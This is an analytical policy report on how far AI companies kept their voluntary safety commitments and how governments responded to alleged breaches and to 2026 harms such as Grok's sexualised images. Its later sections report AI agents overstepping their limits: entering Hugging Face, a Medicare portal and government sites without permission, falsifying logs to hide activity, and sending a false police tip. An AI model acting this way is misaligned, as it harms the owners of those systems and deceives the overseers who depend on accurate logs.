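A zero is stronger evidence of a breach when the company had promised to make something public. Only five companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) got the point for reporting the safety evaluations they had run on significant new models. To deny a breach, the other 11 would have to argue that they had released no model covered by the promise. Eight companies also scored zero on the promise to reward outsiders who report weaknesses. A secret reward scheme can't attract reports, so the lack of public evidence strongly suggests that no working scheme existed. Salesforce, for example, claimed credit for its existing scheme but hadn't specified that it covered AI systems.

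A point doesn't prove that a company kept its promise either. The researchers credited any reasonable step, even if the company did something contradictory elsewhere. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* gave a similar picture a year after the first companies signed. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, told the outlet that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta had reward schemes that excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks for bypassing a model's safeguards. He said OpenAI's scheme excluded all problems with its models. But Wang and colleagues, using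 evidence from up to five months later, gave OpenAI full marks for the same commitment. OpenAI may have widened its scheme by then, or the researchers may have interpreted the commitment more generously than he did.

### The Seoul deadline

The promise to publish a safety framework before the February 2025 Paris summit is the easiest to check. According to AGORA's copy, the framework also had to be "focused on severe risks", so a general statement about responsible AI would not satisfy the promise.

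The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the original 16 signatories just after the summit. It found that ten, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every component of the promise. A company that had published a framework could still be among the ten if it missed one component. Six companies got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The Midas Project also found the risk thresholds vague at every company, including those it credited with considering the most serious dangers.

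METR, a nonprofit that studies how to evaluate frontier models, keeps a simpler count of who has published at all. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 published frameworks in its December 2025 version, by which time four more companies had joined the original 16. This appears to be the latest full count. An earlier list, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names the companies without one, and all of them except Nvidia were still missing in December:

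- Six original signatories: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.
- Two companies that joined later: 01.AI and MiniMax.

IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counted neither. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that none of the three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) had published a framework. Still, the other five companies missing from METR's count come from the United States, France, the United Arab Emirates and South Korea, which co-hosted the summit where the companies made the promise.

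The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), with evidence up to 3 June, covers seven of the signatories. Five had published frameworks, but Mistral and Z.ai (Zhipu's new name) had not, almost 16 months after the deadline. Mistral signed the EU's code of practice, so it must give a framework to the EU's AI Office and may well have one that the public can't read. Such a framework would help Mistral comply with EU law, but it promised in Seoul to publish one.

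These missing frameworks are about the closest thing the field has to an undisputed breach. Mistral and Z.ai both still release large general-purpose models, which would weaken any argument that they need no framework because they don't build frontier models. A signatory making that argument would also have to explain why it signed.

Counting documents also overstates how well the companies that published kept their commitments, because some frameworks leave out the thresholds or the promise to stop that the Seoul text calls for. METR compared the 12 frameworks and found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six have all three: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By this stricter test, the number of signatories that had delivered what they promised falls from 12 of 20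 to 6.

Even those six are not secure. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided their pledges to pause, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

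### Ratings that measure something else

Two other prominent ratings often come up in arguments about broken promises, but neither is mainly a test of whether companies kept them.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared the text of the 12 frameworks with risk-management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria, such as whether a company defines how much risk it will accept and whether an internal auditor is involved. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. The researchers accept that the youth of the field partly explains the low scores. But they also calculated that a company copying its rivals' best existing practice on each criterion would score 54 per cent, so companies could close much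 of the gap now.

A low score here means that a company has promised little. Cohere would score 8 per cent even if it kept every commitment in its framework. The study also found many frameworks too vague for outsiders to determine whether a company had kept them. Most companies use phrases like "may consider" for major decisions such as pausing development, so a company that decides not to pause hasn't broken its commitment.

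The Future of Life Institute's index is broader still, with 37 indicators ranging from dangerous-capability tests to whistleblower protection and military use. Seven outside experts graded nine companies. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute is a campaign group, so its choice of indicators probably reflects its own view of what matters, though it left the grading to the panel. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud never signed the Seoul commitments, so their poor grades can't be evidence that they broke them.

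The index also depends heavily on what companies say about themselves. For instance, it records that Anthropic has put most of its framework into practice, but the source is Anthropic's own answer to a survey. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify such claims and has to assume official reports are truthful.

| Scorecard | Evidence up to | What it measures | Results | What a low result indicates |
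|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | December 2024 | Public evidence for 30 parts of the White House commitments | OpenAI 83%, Apple 13% | No public evidence of compliance |
| The Midas Project | February 2025 | Whether companies met the Seoul framework promise in full | Anthropic B-, six companies F | A missing or incomplete framework |
| METR | December 2025 | Which signatories have published a framework, and what is in it | 12 of 20 published | A missing framework |
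| Stelling and colleagues | 2025 | How much each framework promises | Anthropic 34%, Cohere 8% | Few or vague promises |
| Future of Life Institute | June 2026 | Experts' judgement of safety practice as a whole | Anthropic C+, Mistral F | Poor practice or poor disclosure |

Anthropic's scores depend heavily on the measure used. It comes first or second wherever the table ranks companies, but Wang and colleagues gave it 80 per cent and SaferAI gave it 34 per cent. These figures are compatible because Wang and colleagues measured how much of a short list of promises Anthropic has visibly acted on, while SaferAI compared its written policy with what a nuclear operator would have.

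### Do commitments change what companies do?

A high score could mean that a commitment changed a company's behaviour, or that the company had promised what it was already doing. The White House scores can't distinguish between the two, because Wang and colleagues didn't score the companies before they signed and had no comparison group of companies that never signed. Their automated search also covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, about six months before the first signing, so a company could have earned a point for something it did before it promised anything.

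Companies' existing practices seem to explain much of the difference in their scores. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, while the eight that signed in September averaged 45 per cent. The two extra months are unlikely to explain the gap, because both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off. The researchers hypothesise that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other companies. The forum publishes guidance on meeting voluntary commitments, which may have helped its members, but they are also among the largest AI developers and have more staff to write public documents.

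The Seoul commitments offer better evidence of a real effect, because we know how many companies had published frameworks before the deadline. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) found that four had done so by September 2024, and METR listed 12 by the end of 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so they had to do little to keep the promise. But Amazon, Cohere, Meta and Microsoft did not, and it seems unlikely that all four would have produced similar documents so soon if they hadn't promised to. The EU's code and California's law also call for frameworks, and companies could see both coming, so the promise probably explains only part of the increase.

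In the Future of Life Institute's index, five of the seven Seoul signatories had a framework, while DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which didn't sign, had none. This difference may have more to do with country than with signing, because both companies are Chinese and the Chinese signatories hadn't published frameworks either.

So far there is much better evidence that commitments get companies to write policies than that they get companies to give up anything valuable. Writing a framework takes some staff time, while holding back a finished model could cost a company a large part of its revenue, and the pledges that leading companies have loosened are the ones to hold models back. Grant Fergusson of the digital-policy group EPIC made a similar complaint about the White House commitments, telling Transformer that companies had assembled "the trappings" of responsible development "without a lot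 of the follow-through". The frameworks may matter more than this suggests, since California can now penalise a company for violating the one it has published.

Better reporting would help show how well companies keep their commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report, perhaps six months after signing, on what they did for each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway. Anthropic already publishes a page listing what it has done for each of its commitments, and the researchers suggest that other companies do the same.

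## What followed when companies were accused of breaking their promises?

Few of the gaps in the scorecards became public disputes in which someone accused a named company of breaking a specific promise. In the best-documented dispute, over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a British minister answered questions in Parliament without mentioning the alleged breach.

### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, point out that Google had promised three times to report publicly on its models: in the White House commitments, under the G7 code and in Seoul. In Seoul it also promised to explain how outsiders help assess its models' risks (commitment VIII).

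Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 under an "experimental" label and claimed that the model beat rivals on industry benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It published nothing about safety tests at the time. By early April, according to TIME, Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

The first model card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety tests. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) gives its length as six pages, while TIME gives eight. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document on specific evaluations, reporting "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. The update mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming any. A longer technical report followed in late June.

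Journalists made the accusation first. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Nolan and Kahn in April that such failures were particularly disappointing because the companies had volunteered to produce the reports. In *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, announced a protest for 30 June and expected more than 100 people. Its volunteers also emailed members of Parliament asking them to sign an open letter.

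That letter, PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), came out on 29 August with the signatures of 60 parliamentarians, a number that has since risen to 63. Only 14 of them sit in the House of Commons. The others are members of the House of Lords or of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They accused Google DeepMind, the company's AI division, of a "troubling breach of trust" and asked it to do three things:

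- define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model
- set a timetable for publishing safety reports on future models
- name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, and say when they do it.

The signatories wrote as individual legislators, so their letter counts as criticism and not as a government response.

### The case against Google, clause by clause

PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* argues that Google violated the spirit of commitment I and the letter of commitment VIII.

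The argument about commitment I is the weaker of the two. That clause commits companies to assessing risks before deployment, which is different from committing them to publish the assessment. Google said it had tested the model before release, and its critics haven't produced evidence that it didn't. The clause also says companies should consider outside evaluations, but only "as appropriate".

Google later admitted that UK AISI, the British government's testing institute, had received the model only after its release. This strengthens the charge somewhat, because an institute that sees a model after launch can't help the company decide whether to launch it. But Google could have satisfied the clause with other outside testers. It has named three, though it isn't clear whether they had the model before release.

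On public reporting, the critics have a better case under the White House text than under the Seoul text. AGORA's copy of the Seoul commitments lists reporting on capabilities and limitations among the "current best practices" that companies will follow, but it gives no deadline and little detail about what a report should contain. The White House text has no deadline either, but it specifies that a report should cover safety evaluations and adversarial testing. Google's first card had little on either, so for about a month after the release Google hadn't delivered the report it had described in 2023. Google would also have struggled to argue that the promise didn't cover the model, because it had advertised the model as the best on the market.

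The critics' strongest argument concerns Commitment VIII. In April, Google didn't answer when Nolan and Kahn asked whether UK AISI or its American counterpart had tested the model, and the first card didn't mention outside testing. In the critics' view, Google broke the promise by not saying whether anyone outside the company had tested the model, when it could have kept the promise by saying that nobody had.

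After 28 April, the dispute was about how much explanation the clause requires. The parliamentarians wanted names and dates for each model. Google could reply that the clause refers to its "process" for assessing risks, and that a general description of that process is enough. Google wrote in its 22 April report under the G7 code that it "may use additional external evaluators" when it needs their expertise, but readers can't tell from this whether it did.

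Google probably fell short of commitment VIII for the first month and then met it only minimally. Google disputes this, so it remains an alleged breach.

### Google's defences

Google's spokesperson replied that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that UK AISI and other outside testers had tested its models. The company then told TIME that the other testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. This was much of the information the critics had wanted since April. Publicity probably prompted the disclosure, since Google had failed to answer a similar question from the press earlier and answered this time as TIME prepared to report on the letter.

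Google had first defended itself by pointing to the model's "experimental" label. Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, said on 3 April that Google releases experimental models in a limited way, collects feedback and improves them before a full launch, when it publishes the model card. The Seoul text doesn't define deployment, so a company can argue that a trial doesn't count as deployment. Waiting also makes some sense, since a report on an early version may soon be out of date.

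But a release to hundreds of millions of people is hard to call limited. Doshi also said that Google had already run the safety tests. If so, the experimental label doesn't explain why users had to wait for the results.

The flexible wording is a better defence, because neither the Seoul text nor the White House text sets a publication date. A company can defend a three-week delay more easily than never publishing a report. But people need a safety report most when they start using a model, so a promise with no deadline doesn't protect them much until the report comes out.

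Google could also point out that other companies disclosed as little or less. OpenAI published its safety report on Deep Research, an online research tool, 22 days after release, the same delay as Google's. OpenAI published no report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model". According to Nolan, Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's. TIME noted in late August that xAI had not yet published a safety report for Grok 4, released in July.

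The Seoul text gives OpenAI's argument some support, because it defines frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Google couldn't make the same argument after claiming that Gemini 2.5 Pro led the field. The comparison with other companies suggests that Google drew the most criticism for reasons other than being the worst offender, though it doesn't show that Google kept its promises. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group had focused on Google because DeepMind's headquarters are in London.

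### How the British government answered

The UK had helped broker the Seoul commitments, so it was the most obvious government to respond. In June 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, received a written parliamentary question about whether he would discuss Google's compliance with the company. Feryal Clark, a junior minister in his department, replied on 2 July that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that UK AISI was in discussions with all major developers (Clark, 2025). She also welcomed Google's latest safety framework and its plans to publish safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

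A second, more direct question asked what assessment the government had made of Google's compliance in the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Clark gave the same answer, word for word, on 7 July. On the same day, in *Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, 2025), she answered a question about how the government would get all signatories to honour their commitments. She again mentioned the expectation and the ongoing discussions, and didn't name any other measure.

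Clark never mentioned the late model card or the unnamed testers, and her only specific remarks about Google were favourable. Her answers are closer to silence than to acknowledgement on the response scale, because acknowledging a breach requires at least mentioning it. A more generous reading is that she was diplomatically reminding Google of its promises, and that officials were more direct in private. Even then, the public response went no further than acknowledgement.

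Her answers came before the parliamentarians' letter, and no British minister appears to have replied to it publicly. The South Korean government doesn't appear to have commented on the case. The US administration that collected the 2023 promises had left office two months before Google released the model.

The British department had sidestepped a similar accusation a year earlier. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) notes that four developers agreed at Bletchley to let the government test models before release, but three of them had yet to provide access, according to a later Politico report. When the magazine asked whether voluntary commitments were enough given this problem, the department praised the new commitments instead of addressing the missing access, saying that "the agreements reached in Seoul today speak for themselves".

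Google didn't lose any benefits over Gemini 2.5 Pro either. By December 2025 it had a partnership with the British government, described as a non-binding memorandum to support the government's plans for using AI (Lloyd, *Google*, 2025). The government also said that Google DeepMind would deepen its work with UK AISI, including by sharing technical information with it on what frontier models can do (Lloyd, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The partnership looks like a reward for a company accused of a breach, but it may also give officials more insight into Google's models than they had in March 2025.

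Some evidence suggests that Google's conduct improved. A parliamentary question in January 2026 assumed that Google had given UK AISI its next major model, Gemini 3, before release, and asked whether four other companies had done the same with theirs. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), the minister replied that the government doesn't give "a running commentary" on which models it can test, because of commercial and security sensitivities. If the assumption about Google was right, the company had changed one of the practices its critics attacked. The letter may have contributed, but so may the partnership or Google's own plans.

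The minister's refusal also makes commitment VIII more important. If the government won't say which companies let it test their models, the public can only find out from the companies.

### xAI's late safety framework

xAI published a draft of its promised safety framework as the Paris summit opened in February 2025, but the draft applied only to future models that the company was not yet developing. xAI said it would release a revised version within three months. It let that date pass in May without comment and published the final framework in August, about six months after the summit. Grok 4 came out in the meantime.

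The Midas Project drew attention to the missed date. xAI clearly missed the second deadline, which it had set for itself, whether or not its draft counts as a framework. It could argue that the draft does count and that it therefore met the Seoul deadline. That argument is hard to make because companies were to publish their frameworks "to demonstrate how they have achieved" responsible development, and a draft that doesn't cover any current model can't demonstrate that.

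No government appears to have criticised xAI publicly for the delay. In July, when the revised framework was two months overdue, Clark said she expected all signatories to stand by their agreements, but she didn't name xAI or any other late company. xAI corrected the breach anyway, perhaps more because of the coming European and Californian rules than because of the Seoul promise.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

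Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and promised to hold back models that were too dangerous for its existing safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development when safeguards are inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

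The case for the change is that if a careful company stops while its rivals continue, the most capable models will come from less careful companies. Critics can answer that Anthropic faced competitors in 2023 too, and that a pledge to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company.

Anthropic had already defended a smaller revision in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company's policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which become stricter as models become more dangerous. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The newsletter Obsolete pointed out that Anthropic had released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections without fully defining ASL-4.

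An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels work. Anthropic later added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. But the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests to detect when a model is getting close to the next level, and the new policy didn't include them. A reader of the article raised another possible defence. Anthropic had applied the ASL-3 protections as a precaution, without establishing that the model needed them, so the deadline may not have arrived.

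The spokesperson also rejected the suggestion that Anthropic could change its policy at any time. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy must propose a change, and the board must approve it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to keep itself accountable. This process makes a careless change less likely, but it doesn't give outsiders a say. The main version history on Anthropic's website didn't flag the dropped promise, although a marked-up document linked from the same page discussed it.

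Whether such a revision breaks the Seoul commitments depends on how one reads the sentence that lets companies' approaches evolve. In AGORA's copy, that sentence refers to "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)". On the reading that favours Anthropic, the eight paragraphs are themselves the approaches, so a company can revise even its promise not to develop a model that is too dangerous. That reading would leave companies committed to little more than explaining what they do.

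On a stricter reading, companies may change their methods, such as which tests they run or how they set a threshold, but must still keep the promises in the eight paragraphs. A policy of continuing to develop a dangerous model because a rival is close would then conflict with commitment IV, which has no exception for competition. This reading seems more convincing because the sentence gives "the evolving state of the science" as the reason for flexibility, and a rival's progress doesn't change what scientists know about the risk.

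Even on the stricter reading, Anthropic didn't break commitment IV just by rewriting its policy. It would break the commitment if it developed or deployed a model whose risks it couldn't keep below its thresholds. Contract law has a rule for a party that announces in advance that it won't perform, but the Seoul text has nothing similar. So critics can say at most that Anthropic has given itself permission to break the promise later.

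Neither the British nor the South Korean government appears to have publicly acknowledged the 2025 revision or the 2026 rewrite, let alone objected to either.

### OpenAI and California's SB 53

In February 2026, The Midas Project made the first prominent accusation that a company had broken its own safety framework and, with it, California's frontier AI law (SB 53). It said OpenAI violated the law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

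GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk, meaning it might help someone cause significant harm through hacking. The company's framework calls for special safeguards against misbehavior by these models, for example deceiving users, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. According to The Midas Project, OpenAI released the model without these safeguards.

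OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It argued that the framework requires those safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. The company's tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group had found that the model lacked this autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report it published with the model.

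The critics challenged both parts of the defence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, wrote that the relevant documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. It also doubted the finding on autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI has acknowledged that it lacks a definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes.

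The critics seem to have the stronger argument about timing. A company that finds an ambiguity in its own framework can fix it before releasing a model. If it doesn't, it can choose the meaning after it knows which one suits it. The dispute over autonomy is harder for outsiders to settle because the evidence is mostly OpenAI's own tests and judgements.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI safety, but couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. Prosecutors often give this answer, and it doesn't reveal whether the office was investigating. The official response was therefore unknown as of February 2026, and the case isn't evidence that the state failed to respond or that the law works.

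Still, the law changed what the critics could ask for. In the Gemini case, they could only ask Google to explain itself and ministers to take an interest. In the OpenAI case, an official can seek a penalty, and a court could decide what the framework means. OpenAI also defended itself in more detail than Google did, arguing about the wording and describing its tests. The legal risk may explain this, but the two accusations differ in too many other ways to be sure.

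The case also shows that vague promises remain a problem even under a binding law. Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, said the law sets a low standard, yet OpenAI could still use the wording of its own framework to dispute that it had fallen short.

### What the cases have in common

None of these accusations is known to have led a government to demand a correction, remove a benefit or impose a penalty. Clark's answers on Gemini come closest to an acknowledgement-only response, and they qualify only on a generous reading. The accusations against xAI and Anthropic drew even less of a response from governments.

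The companies still corrected some of what their critics complained about. Google published a fuller report and eventually named its testers, and xAI published its framework. These corrections came late and required little sacrifice. Anthropic hasn't restored its pledge to pause, which would require far more sacrifice to keep.

A few publicised cases can't show how governments usually respond. Campaigners and journalists chose them, partly for convenience, and all involve American companies. The missing frameworks of Mistral and Z.ai are clearer breaches than anything Google did over Gemini, but have received much less attention. Most of the evidence on official responses also comes from one government, the UK's.

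This selection could bias the picture in either direction. Governments have more reason to respond to famous cases than to obscure ones, so their failure to respond to these cases suggests they didn't respond to lesser-known ones either. But if an official phones a company and the company quietly fixes the problem, the case never becomes public. None of these disputes involved harm, and a government that ignores a late document might react differently to an attack or an accident.

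| Case | Alleged breach | Company's reply | Known government response | Step on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Late and thin safety report, unnamed testers | Denied a breach, later named testers | UK minister restated her expectations and made no finding | Between silence and acknowledgement |
| xAI, safety framework (2025) | Final version about six months after the Paris summit | Published it in August 2025 | None that named xAI | Silence |
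| Anthropic, ASL-4 (2025) | Did not fully define the next safety level as promised | Said that a later revision had replaced the promise | None | Silence |
| Anthropic, pledge to pause (2026) | Dropped the pledge | Published the new policy | None | Silence |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex (2026) | Released a model without safeguards in its own framework | Denied a breach, called the wording ambiguous | Attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation | Unknown as of February 2026 |

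## How did governments respond when AI systems caused harm in 2026?

The disputes over Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing safety frameworks involved no visible harm, which might explain why governments did so little about them. In 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people on a large scale, and AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) from several companies got into outside computer systems without permission. Governments reacted faster and more forcefully to these events than to any late document. But they relied mainly on national law, and the largest investigations they opened had not led to a penalty by mid-October.

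### Grok's sexualised images

In December 2025 Grok began producing thousands of sexualised images an hour of people who hadn't consented, including children, according to Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026). Users uploaded a photograph and told Grok to undress the person in it.

Governments responded one by one. Indonesia and Malaysia banned Grok. California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter. Brazil's chief prosecutor gave the social network X, where Grok has an account, five days to stop the images or face legal action. French authorities raided X's Paris offices, and the European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok.

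All of these go further than any known government response to Gemini. The letter is a demand for correction, the third step on the response scale. A ban cuts the company off from its users in a whole country, so it ranks at the fifth step or higher.

Ofcom, Britain's regulator for communications and online safety, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and gave it four days to explain how it was protecting British users. It opened a formal investigation on 12 January. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) lists the legal duties in question, which include assessing the risk of illegal content before making a significant change to the service and taking illegal images down quickly. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the worst cases, it can ask a court to make internet providers block the site.

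Nine months later, Ofcom had not reached a decision. It announced in mid-October that it had gathered its evidence and would now determine whether X had complied. If it believes X has not, it must issue a provisional view and let the company reply before making a final decision.

During the investigation, Ofcom discovered that some accounts could see pornography on X without passing an age check. X fixed this after Ofcom raised it, before any finding or fine.

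Ofcom had much less power over the separate Grok app. Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026) explains that Britain's Online Safety Act covers only some chatbots. Ofcom said in January that gaps in the law prevented it from investigating illegal images that people created inside the app. Even so, xAI blocked the app from producing images of real people in revealing clothes after Ofcom approached the company. It later stopped British users from making or viewing pornography with the app's image generator.

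This is fairly good but not conclusive evidence that a mild response can work, because Ofcom was investigating X at the time and Elon Musk controls both X and xAI, which gave xAI a reason to cooperate. The corrections were also incomplete. Reuters had found that Grok still made sexualised images even when users told it the subjects had not consented, according to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026).

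Just Security calls the governments' response fragmented. xAI restricted the images only in places where they were illegal, so users elsewhere could still make them. The article argues that governments failed even though this was an easy case, since no country protects child sexual abuse material as free expression. It seems right that governments didn't coordinate, but the claim that national action achieved little is less convincing, because xAI did add restrictions where governments had laws to apply.

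### The agent intrusions

Several companies' agents got into systems they had no permission to enter, mostly during tests. In July, nearly 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. OpenAI's models also had unexpected contact with the websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, though the company says they saw only public information there (Keith 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

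Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a security test in May, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (2026). Anthropic also reported intrusions. In October, its models tried to get into government sites, and one sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

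The most detailed record of a government's response comes from Australia, where an OpenAI agent entered a website belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance system.

### The Medicare portal case

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

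OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of test and training runs. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion and at least 29 days after the team recorded it.

The notice was emailed at 2.42 am to an inbox for security tips from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, saw the email about 36 hours later. On 15 September they confirmed the weakness, rated the incident low in impact and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident only on 19 September.

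So the government added nine days to OpenAI's delay. A better communication channel could have shortened both delays. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email. By then OpenAI's security team had known about the intrusion for weeks.

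Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the incident on 24 September, Australian time. He had told Altman of Australia's "extreme concern", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), and he criticised the company for taking so long. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that he also objected to how OpenAI had sent the notice. His government set up a taskforce to review the incident and consider whether anyone had committed an offence. Marles, however, publicly described the impact as "relatively minor".

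A head of government named the company and complained directly to its chief executive. This alone was a stronger acknowledgement than any company received over a late safety report.

A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Altman declined to appear and sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who opened with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon said the company's response "was not good enough" and that it should have informed those affected much sooner. He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first, and that it had learned to give notice even with partial information.

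Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* covers the same hearing and reports that OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites. The company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Kwon agreed that the Medicare intrusion might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't written to Services Australia. He also said OpenAI would welcome mandatory reporting.

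On 10 November, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but his government kept the full report secret. The government plans mandatory safety standards for AI developers and a regulator that can test models and impose "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) and HeadTopics. Officials will also examine a new offence of failing to prevent an AI system from causing harm. The legislation is due in 2027.

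The recommendations are more cautious than some of the headlines. Recommendation 3, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is that the government should "consider" mandatory reporting within a time limit. Accepting it commits the government only to considering such a rule, though Albanese said that national standards due by the end of the year would set out how companies must report incidents.

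HeadTopics reports that the intrusion broke no current Australian law and that OpenAI isn't expected to face consequences. The federal police told Parliament that they hadn't opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government, however, had publicly announced the incident and asked a taskforce whether it was criminal.

OpenAI faced severe criticism and an uncomfortable hearing, but nothing stronger. The response may go much further for the industry as a whole if Parliament passes the planned law. The response scale doesn't capture this well because it classifies what governments do to the company at fault, whereas Australia mainly responded by writing rules for every company's future conduct.

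There is a good argument for leaving OpenAI unpunished. The harm was small, and the company reported an intrusion that the government had missed. A heavy fine might discourage other companies from reporting, and the Australian plan is expected to protect those that report on time. The argument is weaker for the delay than for the intrusion, because OpenAI could easily have sent the same email in August.

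### Other responses, and what they cost

The companies' own measures may have cost them more than anything a government imposed. Keith reports that OpenAI delayed the launch of its newest model around the end of September over safety concerns. OpenAI also told the Australian public that it was spending more than $500,000 a day, or roughly $15 million a month, on searching its records for similar incidents. Kwon said that the share of OpenAI's computing power devoted to alignment (making models behave as intended) had risen to a low double-digit percentage.

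These responses came from the accused company, not from others. Still, the Seoul commitments call for a company to hold back a model if it can't control a severe risk, and OpenAI held one back without a public order from any government. It was also under investigation and preparing to sell shares to the public, so its motives are hard to separate.

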